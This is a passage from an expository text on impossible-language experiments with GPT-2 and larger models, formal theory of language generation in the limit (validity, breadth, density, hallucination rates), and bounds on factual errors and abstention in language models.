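Transformational grammars can generate some languages that nobody would call possible human languages. One example is the list of every computer program that eventually stops. A computer can produce this list by running all programs side by side and recording each one that finishes. But no procedure can always tell that a program doesn't belong on the list, because a program that is still running might stop later. Janssen and colleagues (1977), in *Restrictions on transformational grammars reducing the generative power*, concluded that the theory of transformational grammar was too powerful, since not every transformational grammar is a possible grammar of a natural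 language.

Peters and Ritchie thus showed that the formal theory, as a claim about which sets of sentences can be human languages, excluded almost nothing. Like Model A, it had perfect recall and almost no precision, but over languages instead of strings. They did not show that any linguist's grammar of English overgenerates. They also did not show that a child could learn all these languages, because a theory of learning might limit children to a small subset of them.

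Berwick (1984), in *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity, and Modern Linguistic Theories*, traces the excess power in the proof to unlimited deletion rather than to transformations in general. Peters had shown that sentences like the one about the canoe can be embedded in one another, and that each round at least doubles the number of clauses in the deep structure. Ten rounds multiply it by more than 1,000. Later versions of the theory leave a silent placeholder where the deleted copy was, so each round adds one element and the proof no longer applies directly.

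Other linguists turned to theories that generate only narrower classes of languages, such as the context-free ones. But a narrower class can still be the wrong one. Berwick points out that the class of context-free languages is not exactly the class of natural languages.

### The charge against language models

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a similar criticism of ChatGPT in the *New York Times* in 2023, writing that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Andrea Moro and colleagues made the same claim that year. If they are right, a model's success on English explains little about human language, because the model would have done just as well on a language that no community could speak.

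The usual examples of impossible languages have rules that count words and ignore phrases, such as "put the negative marker after the third word". Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, review the evidence from people, which is mixed. In a 1993 experiment, neither a gifted language learner nor a group of ordinary adults could master a rule that marked emphasis on the third word. In a 2003 experiment, German speakers did learn such a rule in altered versions of Italian and Japanese. But they responded faster to the natural rules, and only the natural rules were associated with activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language. So an "impossible" rule may be one that people learn as a puzzle rather than as a language.

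Researchers train the same neural network on English and on altered English and compare the results, because asking what a network can represent is as uninformative here as asking which strings it can produce.

### Reversed, shuffled and counting English

Mitchell and Bowers trained a recurrent network on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. In each altered version, a marker appears at a random point in the sentence and something unnatural happens after it:

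- The rest of the sentence runs backwards, so that "The man whose dog barks likes apples" continues after "dog" with "apples likes barks".
- One random word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes.
- Every later word changes into another word according to a fixed, random code.

They then tested whether the network gave a higher score to the verb form that agreed with its subject. The network was right 79.3% of the time on ordinary English, 79.3% with reversal, 73.2% with repetition and 75.6% with the code. None of the differences was significant, but the standard errors ranged from 1.6 to 4.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a real drop of five points. It also tested only one feature of grammar.

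Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested many more languages on transformers. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 100 million words of English, with five training runs for each language. Applied to "she waters the plants every morning", some of their rules work like this:

- Full reversal gives "morning every plants the waters she".
- Even-odd order puts every second word first, which gives "she the every waters plants morning".
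- A counting rule removes the ending of the verb and puts a singular or plural marker four words later, as in "she water the plants every morning S". In the control language the marker comes straight after "water".

Other versions shuffled words within small windows, shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way, or shuffled each sentence at random.

Random shuffling produced the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the shuffles within windows, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity than larger ones. Unaltered English always had the lowest perplexity of this group. But reversed English and the counting languages came close to their controls.

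For the counting languages, Kallini and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the marker in the right place. The control model gave it the highest probability. The other models also learned the rule, but less well, and they did better at counting tokens (the word pieces a model works with) than whole words. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased toward languages in which words that predict each other are close together, a property called information locality. In their view, people share this bias, which makes language models relevant to the question of what a learner must know in advance.

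A higher perplexity can come from the language rather than the learner. Suppose English allows only one order for the five different words of a sentence. Shuffling them at random gives 120 equally likely orders, so even a perfect model needs an extra $\log_2 120$, or 6.9, bits to encode the sentence. Its perplexity per word is then 2.6 times as high as on English. So the result for random shuffling isn't evidence about human-like preferences.

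The other rules are reversible. Each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence with the same length and probability, so a perfect model would have the same perplexity on both languages. Any difference in perplexity is due to the learner, so the results for reversal, counting and fixed shuffles are the informative ones.

### Nine languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison in nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. For each language, they trained GPT-2 models on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and on six altered versions of that text: full reversal, partial reversal, two kinds of shuffle, a marker three tokens after each verb, and a swap of the first and third tokens.

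If GPT-2 is biased toward natural languages, its perplexity during training should be lower on the original language than on the altered version. It was lower in 28 of the 54 pairs, compared with 27 expected by chance ($p = 0.892$). The local shuffle was harder than the original in eight of the nine languages, while full reversal and the swap were each easier than the original in seven.

Most pairs of curves nearly coincided. Counting only the direction of each gap gives a negligible gap the same weight as a large one, and the reported computing time suggests one training run for each version. The result therefore shows that the gaps are small and unstable, but it is weaker evidence that there are none.

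Ziv and colleagues also compared the languages with one another. Each altered version was about as hard for GPT-2 as its original, and Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other languages. They conclude that GPT-2 doesn't distinguish possible from impossible languages and lacks the human biases that would lead it to do so. Part of this clustering comes from the method, though, because a reversible rule leaves a language's predictability unchanged, and Russian text split at spaces is harder to predict than English regardless of the learner's biases.

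In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) had reached a milder conclusion with 12 languages. GPT-2 largely but not perfectly separated the real languages from the impossible ones.

Results seem to depend heavily on small choices of set-up. Kallini and colleagues found fully reversed English about as easy to learn as the control, while Ziv and colleagues, who used different tokenization and a different learning-rate warm-up, found it slightly easier. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 ended with a loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, in a single run of each. Ziv and colleagues argue that if learning curves explained which languages exist, the explanation shouldn't depend on such settings.

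### Larger models

All of these transformers were small. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on its control.

| Version of English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
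| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Even-odd order | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Reversal after a random point | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |

The gaps narrow for every rule that a model could in principle undo. Jia and colleagues say this agrees with Chomsky's claim that the models learn both kinds of language. They think large models rely more on meaning and less on word order.

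The models in the table differ in more than size. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered English. A model that already knows English only has to learn how the text was altered. Within a single family, the gaps shrink slowly as models grow, and the fixed shuffle stayed about 22% harder from the smallest Qwen model up to the one with 7 billion parameters. Qwen's perplexity on the unaltered text was only about 2.5, which is implausibly low for ordinary English, so it may have seen much of this public text before. The experiment shows that large pretrained models can learn impossible languages, but not that they would have learned them from scratch as easily as English.

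### What ease of learning can settle

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the earlier results as support for Chomsky. They argue that several impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and that the hard ones were just random or more complex. No learning method does well on all data, so failure on a scrambled language is expected, but success on a language that humans can't learn counts against the model as a theory of human learners.

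This is right about random shuffling, and partly right about the fixed shuffles, which require a separate order for every sentence length. It fits even-odd order less well, because even-odd order is a single simple rule but was clearly harder for GPT-2 to learn than English.

The two sides are also testing different claims, both of them strong. Kallini and colleagues have good evidence against "equal facility", which one reliable gap on a reversible rule is enough to refute. Bowers and Mitchell have good evidence against the claim that language models learn in a human way, because the models easily learn reversed English.

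A learner can still be biased against an impossible language that it eventually learns. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) describes a neural network with a built-in linguistic theory of syllables, under which certain languages are impossible. The network could still learn these languages, but it needed far more training data than it did for possible ones. The amount of data a neural network needs is therefore a sensible measure of its bias. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect with word orders that are unusual but not impossible. Models learned these more slowly, but sometimes just as well in the end.

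Hunter (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues never compare a counting rule with one based on phrases. In their control language, the marker comes right after the verb, which a learner can treat as counting zero words. A preference for the control might therefore be a preference for short distances, as information locality predicts, rather than for the phrase-based rules that Chomsky has in mind.

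### Judging and generating come apart

Perplexity and learning speed are also indirect measures, because they don't show what a model trained on an impossible language can do with it. If a language doesn't occur because learners can't cope with it, some specific ability should fail when they try to learn it. *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* (Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater, 2026) tests two candidates, sensitivity to grammar and sentence production, on GPT-2-style models trained on altered versions of English.

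Janarthan and colleagues tested sensitivity with BLiMP's minimal pairs. The models' accuracy fell only gradually as the language became less natural. The decline followed information locality, meaning that accuracy depended on how close together the altered language kept words that predict each other. They tested production by having the models write. The models showed pronounced failures on this test and produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths.

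Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model of ordinary English puts 1% of its probability on wrong words at each step, and a model of an impossible language puts 3% there. On a minimal pair, both models will nearly always give the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. But when they generate text, these errors accumulate with each word.

| Sentence length | Error-free sentences at 1% per word | Error-free sentences at 3% per word |
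|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 95% | 86% |
| 10 words | 90% | 74% |
| 40 words | 67% | 30% |

Long sentences may also be harder for a second reason, since rules that separate related words separate them further as the sentence grows.

Dentella and colleagues found the reverse in the GPT-3 models, which wrote largely grammatical English but couldn't identify which sentences were wrong. The researchers asked the models for judgments, whereas BLiMP compares probabilities, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that a model's score for judging sentences is a poor measure of its precision in writing them.

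Small gaps in perplexity could hide the same failure. Writing rubbish half of the time raises a model's perplexity by only about 3.5% on 20-word sentences, and Qwen2.5's perplexity on partly reversed English was 2.9% above its control. Qwen2.5 may write rubbish much less often than that, since the gap could also come from producing good sentences in the wrong proportions, but we can't tell which from perplexity alone.

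Janarthan and colleagues suggest that failures of production and transmission could explain why impossible languages don't exist. If speakers of such a language could recognise good long sentences but seldom produce them, their children would learn mostly from short or faulty ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers reproduced faulty strings about as often as their training data contained them, and learners who did the same would pass on the old errors and add their own. If each generation spoiled 10% of the remaining good long sentences, 35% would survive ten generations, compared with 90% if each generation spoiled 1%. A modest difference in precision could determine whether a language lasts, if children copy errors instead of correcting them.

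This account doesn't require impossible languages to be unlearnable, and it treats the quality of what a learner produces as more important than how fast it learns. The evidence for it comes from small models and altered English. Jia and colleagues measured only perplexity, so we don't know whether larger models would write long sentences in these languages as well as they predict them.

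## Learning to generate from examples alone: validity against breadth

The GPT-2 models that learned reversed and shuffled English were trained only on example sentences, with no list of wrong sentences to avoid. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can, in principle, identify a language from correct examples alone, and Dana Angluin completed the answer in 1980. Since 2024 theorists have asked instead whether the learner can generate strings from the language. They judge it by validity, which is close to precision and means that the learner eventually produces only correct strings, and by breadth, which is close to recall and is how much of the language it eventually covers.

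### Why examples don't correct a guess that is too large

Gold's set-up is a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary picks a language from a list that the learner knows. It then shows the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list but is never told whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

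Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. If the true language is the even-length strings, no example can rule out the set of all strings. A learner can still succeed by guessing the even-length strings until an odd-length one appears. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that this guess is correct, because the adversary can always delay the first odd-length string.

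Every strategy can fail when the list of candidates is infinite. Suppose the utterances are "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on, each identified by its number of words, and the list of candidates is as follows.

- $A$ contains every number.
- $P_0$ contains the powers of 2, which are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
- $P_1$ contains the powers of 2 plus the number 3.
- $P_2$ contains the powers of 2 plus 3 and 5.
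- $P_3$ contains the powers of 2 plus 3, 5 and 6, and each later candidate adds the next number that isn't a power of 2.

The adversary starts with powers of 2. The learner must eventually guess $P_0$, because otherwise the adversary can show powers of 2 forever and the learner fails on $P_0$. Once the learner guesses $P_0$, the adversary shows 3 and then more powers of 2 until the learner guesses $P_1$. Then it shows 5, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that language. If it makes them all, the adversary ends up showing every number, so the language is $A$ and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. Kleinberg and Mullainathan review the same argument for sets of evenly spaced integers.

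Angluin worked out which lists avoid this problem. Her condition, restated in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026), is that every candidate has a finite "tell-tale" set of its own strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. $A$ has no tell-tale set, because some $P_j$ contains any given finite set of numbers. The lists of all finite-state languages and all context-free languages also fail the condition.

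### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed only the learner's task. After each example, the learner must now produce a string that belongs to the language and that the adversary has not already shown. It generates in the limit if all its outputs are correct from some point on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

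With the two candidates above, the learner can produce even strings, which are correct whichever candidate is true. A similar strategy works for any finite list of candidates. Some groups of candidates have only finitely many strings in common. Once the learner has seen more strings than the largest of these finite overlaps, the candidates that are still possible must share infinitely many strings, all of which are safe to produce.

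Infinite lists are harder. A learner can fail if it goes through the list in order and keeps each candidate until an example rules it out. If the list begins with $A$, no example ever rules it out, so when the language is $P_2$ the learner keeps producing wrong numbers such as 6 and 7. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does the following at step $t$.

1. Take the first $t$ candidates on the list and drop any that an example has ruled out.
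2. Keep the "critical" ones. A candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Choose the last critical candidate, and produce its first string that neither player has used.

Suppose the list is $A, P_0, P_1, P_2, \dots$, the language is $A$, and the adversary alternates between powers of 2 and other numbers.

| Step | Adversary shows | Candidates still possible | Candidate chosen | Learner produces |
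|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $A$ | $A$ | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | $A$ | $A$ | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | $A$, $P_1$ | $P_1$ | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | $A$, $P_2$ | $P_2$ | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | $A$, $P_2$, $P_3$ | $P_2$ | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | $A$, $P_3$, $P_4$ | $P_3$ | 64 |

The proof that the outputs become correct starts with the candidates that come before the true language. Any of these that doesn't contain all of the true language lacks some string that the adversary must eventually show, and that string rules the candidate out. After finitely many steps, all such candidates are gone and the true language is critical. Each critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it, so the last one is then either the true language or a part of it, and its strings are all correct. The learner can't tell when this has happened, so it must always choose the last critical candidate.

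The learner gives up coverage to stay correct. If the adversary continues in the same way, the learner produces only powers of 2. All its outputs are correct, but they include only 19 of the first million numbers, and the share falls towards zero as the range grows. The learner keeps to powers of 2 because the examples up to any step would also fit one of the $P$ languages, which excludes most numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, and its later narrowing with mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of what it should cover.

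### When full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner can have validity and complete breadth together. In their main setting the examples come at random from a probability distribution over the language, and the learner turns them into a generator, which is itself a distribution over strings. If $K$ is the language, $S_n$ the set of $n$ training examples and $G_n$ the resulting generator, then having both means that

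$$\mathrm{Supp}(G_n) = K \setminus S_n$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The generator can then produce every correct string that it hasn't seen, and nothing else.

One theorem rules out achieving both validity and breadth when the list of candidate languages is not identifiable in the limit and a program can determine whether the generator can produce any given string. Every generator that writes one token at a time meets the second condition, including today's large language models. An ordinary neural model already fails on validity because it gives every string some probability. By the theorem, no rule for cutting off unlikely words can give such a model both properties on these lists.

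Suppose a learner in Gold's game, where the argument is easiest to follow, achieved both validity and breadth. At step $n$, one could guess the earliest candidate on the list that agrees with the learner's generator, plus the examples so far, on the first $n$ strings. Every wrong candidate differs from the true language on some string, so as $n$ grows this check eliminates all the wrong candidates listed before the true language. The guesses would then settle on the true language, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible. Random examples don't remove the obstacle, because Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a list that is not identifiable in Gold's game is not reliably identifiable from random examples either.

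If the list of candidate languages is identifiable, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth. If breadth is not required, a learner can generate validly from any countable list, with a probability of error that falls exponentially with the number of examples.

They also tried two weaker demands. One lets the generator miss finitely many correct strings, and the other lets it make errors as long as its output is closer to the true language than to any other candidate. On a non-identifiable list, no generator can meet either demand if it satisfies the second condition and is stable, meaning that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later built a list on which no generator of any kind achieves full breadth. They and Kalavasis's group then extended the result to every list that violates a variant of Angluin's condition.

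### Measuring partial coverage

Missing one string and missing nearly all of them both count as failures of full breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, replace this with a number. List the strings of the language $K$ as $k_1, k_2, k_3$ and so on, and let $O$ be the set of all correct strings that the learner produces over the whole game. The lower density is

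$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_n\}|}{n},$$

the same limiting share that Strauss and colleagues use as recall for infinite languages. The original algorithm can have a density of zero, as in the table. Kleinberg and Wei found one that always reaches at least 1/8, and in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) they raised this to 1/2 for every countable list.

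The list of "ha" languages shows how a learner can cover so much without making infinitely many errors. Suppose the learner answers each power of 2 with the smallest unused power of 2, and any other number with the smallest unused number that isn't a power of 2. If the language is $P_3$, the adversary can show only three numbers that aren't powers of 2, so at most three answers can be wrong. If the language is $A$, no answer is wrong. On the sequence in the table, this learner would eventually produce every number except 1 and 3. Kleinberg and Wei's general algorithm also returns to the larger language infinitely often, but goes beyond the true language only finitely often.

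No learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows the language from the start. The adversary moves first and can always show the smallest unused string, so it gets at least half of the first $n$ strings before the learner does. Strings the adversary has already shown don't count for the learner, so a density of 1/2 doesn't mean that the learner has failed to learn half of the language. If the learner produces $C$ strings for every example, the limit becomes $C/(C+1)$, or 0.9 for nine strings.

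This result is compatible with the impossibility of full breadth, partly because density counts outputs over the whole game, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues ask what the learner could produce at a single moment. The two measures can differ greatly. Kleinberg and Wei also studied learners that name the candidate they are generating from at each step. On some lists, including the "ha" list, such a learner has to return infinitely often to candidates that cover almost none of the language, but its total output can still reach a density of 1/2.

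They also considered an adversary that shows only part of the language, as any real collection of text does. If that part has a lower density of $\alpha$, the learner can always reach $\alpha/2$. For example, if the learner is shown 40% of a language, its own outputs can cover 20%.

### Large gaps in a dense output

Density is an average, so it can hide long gaps. A generator that skips the strings from number $2^k$ to number $2^k + k$ for every $k$ misses only about 200 of the first million strings and has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure the share that a learner covers in every long stretch of the language. If neighbouring strings are similar in topic or style, a long gap means a whole kind of text is missing.

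The learner with density 1/2 on the "ha" list has this weakness. If the adversary shows a thousand consecutive numbers far up the list, the learner answers with small numbers and covers almost nothing in that stretch. A better learner would group the numbers into neighbouring pairs, separately for powers of 2 and for the others, and answer each number with its partner. It would then cover about half of every long stretch. But Kleinberg and Wei show that on some lists every valid learner must leave arbitrarily large gaps.

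*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) determines the largest share of each language on a list that a learner can cover. For any value from 0 to 1/2, some language on some list has exactly that maximum. If the strings lie along a line, one learner can reach the maximum for every language on the list. Language models usually represent texts as points with many coordinates. With two or more coordinates, there may be no such learner, because the best strategy for one language can give worse coverage if the true language is another.

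### Errors that never stop

All these results require the learner to stop making errors at some point. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let it continue, provided that errors make up at most a share $\beta$ of its outputs in the long run. This matters for uncountable collections of languages. It does not expand what a learner can generate from countable collections, since a learner can already generate from these with finitely many errors.

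One of their examples is a tree in which every node has two branches below it. A node at depth $d$ holds $d$ strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. Once the adversary shows a string from a node, the node's other strings are safe to produce. When it shows the last of them, the learner has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other. This forces one error per node, so the errors never stop, but their share falls to zero because deeper nodes hold more strings. After 10 nodes the learner has made 10 errors in 55 steps, or 18%, and after 100 nodes it has made 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%.

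Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$ with $0 < \beta \le 1$, there is a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is $\beta$. The collection of all infinite sets of numbers has a lowest error rate of 1. The adversary can always show a number larger than any that either player has used and declare that the language contains only the numbers it has shown, so the learner never produces a correct string.

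They find a similar hierarchy for error rate and density together. For every density $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2 and every such $\beta$, there is a collection that a learner can generate with density $\alpha$ and error rate $\beta$. The learner can't lower the error rate by accepting a lower density, or raise the density by making more errors.

A simpler collection, made up of every set of numbers that includes the powers of 2, shows why extra errors may not increase coverage. A learner that outputs only powers of 2 is always right but has a density of zero. If it tries any other number, the adversary can leave that number out of the language, which adds an error and no coverage. The "ha" languages all belong to this collection, but a learner can reach a density of 1/2 on them because the adversary can leave numbers out only in ways that match the list. It is an open question whether more errors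 can increase coverage on any collection.

A learner can also have a low error rate even when a large share of the different strings it produces are wrong. The rules let a learner repeat a string until the adversary shows it. Suppose a learner produces one correct string 99 times, then a new wrong string once, and keeps repeating this pattern with new strings. Only 1% of its outputs are wrong, but half of the different strings it produces are. Weighted precision and precision by counting differ in the same way for Model C in the toy language.

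Panigrahi and colleagues therefore redo the analysis with repeated outputs banned, so that the share of wrong outputs equals the share of wrong strings. The hierarchy still holds, both for error rates alone and for error rates combined with densities. In the construction for a rate of 20%, one box holds 20 strings, and every language in the collection contains exactly 18 of them, so a tenth of the box is wrong. But the learner produces only half of the box before the adversary shows the rest. The adversary can make the learner's first two strings the wrong ones, so two of its ten are errors.

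### What the game leaves out

The guarantees don't limit how long a learner can take to succeed. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) uses a collection in which each language contains all but finitely many strings. The collection is countable, so a learner can generate from it in the limit. But for any number of steps, some language in the collection excludes every string the learner has produced up to then. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) mentions newer work on deadlines for producing the more important strings and the tradeoff between these deadlines and errors.

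The theory also mostly leaves out computing resources. The learner can take unlimited time over each step and remember every example. Panigrahi and colleagues call for a theory that accounts for these resources. Some work on memory has begun. For example, in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), Nicolas Flammarion and colleagues relate a learner's memory to how much of the language it learns.

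Assuming a worst-case order makes the positive results stronger evidence about real models and the negative ones weaker. An algorithm that succeeds for every order also succeeds on ordinary text, but one that fails for some orders may still work in practice, because nobody arranges ordinary text to defeat a learner. Kalavasis and colleagues use random examples, which are closer to practice, though their learner still has to succeed for every possible distribution over the language.

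Finally, every string in the game is either in or out of a language, whereas speakers give real sentences graded ratings and disagree with one another. Density also doesn't reflect how often strings occur unless the chosen order puts common strings first.

### Examples labelled as wrong

Labelled errors remove the conflict in theory. Suppose the adversary shows both correct and incorrect strings, each labelled accurately, and every string eventually appears. The simple strategy of going through the list in order now works, because any wrong candidate differs from the true language on some string, and the label on that string rules it out. If the language is $P_3$, the learner stays with $A$ until it sees that 7 is wrong. The correct strings 3, 5 and 6 then rule out $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the learner stays with $P_3$ for good. Gold showed in 1967 that this works for every countable list.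 Once a learner has identified the language, it can produce all of it and nothing else, so Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that validity and full breadth are then compatible.

They take this as evidence that human feedback after pre-training could reduce errors without narrowing a model's output. Chat tuning has tended to narrow output, but its feedback differs from the kind the theorem assumes, because a good reply can lose a comparison. The theorem requires that every string eventually gets a correct label and that no string in the language is ever labeled "wrong".

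## When correct means true: factual errors and abstention

The theorems about generation do not specify what makes a string correct. If "correct" means true, a model can write faultless English and still have very low precision. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each answered in good English with a plausible but wrong title and year.

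Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training produces factual errors even if the training text contains none. A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training sentences, so their proof has to show why a well-trained model does neither.

### From judging statements to generating them

The proof uses the generator as a judge. Take a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Half of a test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as the training distribution produces them, and the other half of errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be its share of wrong verdicts, and let $\text{err}$ be the share of its own output that is wrong, which is one minus the weighted precision. Then

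$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements the model accepts.

Suppose the statements are about the birthdays of 1,000 people, and the training distribution mentions each person equally often. If we ignore 29 February, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each statement gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000.

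As a judge, the model rejects every false statement and 200 of the 1,000 true ones. It is therefore wrong on a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or about 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

The argument first considers the errors that the model accepts. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds more than $1/|E|$ to the generation errors but only half of $1/|E|$ to the judging errors, which explains the factor of 2. The second part considers the true statements that the model rejects, which carry some share of the training distribution, 0.2 in the example. If $\delta$ is zero, the model puts the same share of its own probability on rejected statements. Valid statements can account for very little of this share, because there are few of them and the model gives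 each rejected one a tiny probability, so the rest must be on errors.

### When the bound is weak

The term $|V|/|E|$ makes the bound useless if valid answers are about as numerous as errors. A true-or-false question has one of each, so the term is 1 and cancels everything else. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with $C$ options and one right answer:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt},$$

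where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest rate of wrong verdicts that any model of a given kind can reach with any cut-off. Their example is a three-word chain that has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He". As in the "ever" sentences, the pronoun is out of the chain's reach, so $\text{opt}$ is 1/2 and, with two options, at least half of its endings are wrong.

A large $\delta$ also weakens the bound, so a model with a large $\delta$ can avoid errors altogether. If the birthday model put the last fifth of its probability on "I don't know" instead of on guesses, it would make no errors, $\delta$ would be 0.2, and the bound would fall below zero.

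Ordinary training works against this solution. Because the text contains the 200 missing birthdays, a model that gives them no probability has infinite log loss. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the log loss as one scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. Unless $\delta$ is zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so training should make $\delta$ small. A model with a small $\delta$ is calibrated in a weak sense.

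Chat tuning does not minimise log loss, so it can produce a model with a large $\delta$ and few errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

### Facts that appear once

The birthday example assumes that the model has missed 200 people. To estimate how much a real text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use the idea behind Good–Turing smoothing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and those of two local people once each. If one mention is removed at random, the chance that none of the other nine is about the same person is 2 in 10. So about 20% of further mentions should be of people the text doesn't cover.

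A calibrated model puts about 20% of its probability on people missing from the text, and nearly all of its guesses about them are wrong. The facts that appear once are only a way to estimate how much is missing, and the model may reproduce those facts correctly. The 20% is a share of mentions rather than people, and half of the people in this small text appear only once.

If $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ the share of them that appear once, the theorem for arbitrary facts says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

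$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays it is 364. With $\text{sr}$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, 100 million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18%. A million guarantee only about 8%, and 10,000 guarantee nothing. The result allows for training text that contains many "I don't know" answers.

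Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no independent notion of truth, because it treats anything the distribution of documents can produce as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This is precision by support, as defined at the start, with documents in place of speakers. The 2025 version avoids this problem by letting $V$ include true statements that never occur in the training text.

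*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, discusses cases where the theorem's bound is uninformative. Country capitals occur many times in any large text, so $\text{sr}$ is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low $\text{sr}$, because people repeat them on websites and in other publications, yet models have often invented references. These errors are consistent with a lower bound, but they show that facts appearing once explain only some of the errors models make. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

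### Raising precision by answering less

In tests of factual knowledge, abstaining means giving no specific answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA to measure the effect of abstaining. It has 4,326 short-answer questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A chatbot grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the right answer counts as incorrect even if it hedges.

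If $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{c+i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{c+i+n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Wei and colleagues describe their measures "correct given attempted" and "overall correct" as similar to precision and recall. A model that answers every question has equal precision, recall and $F_1$.

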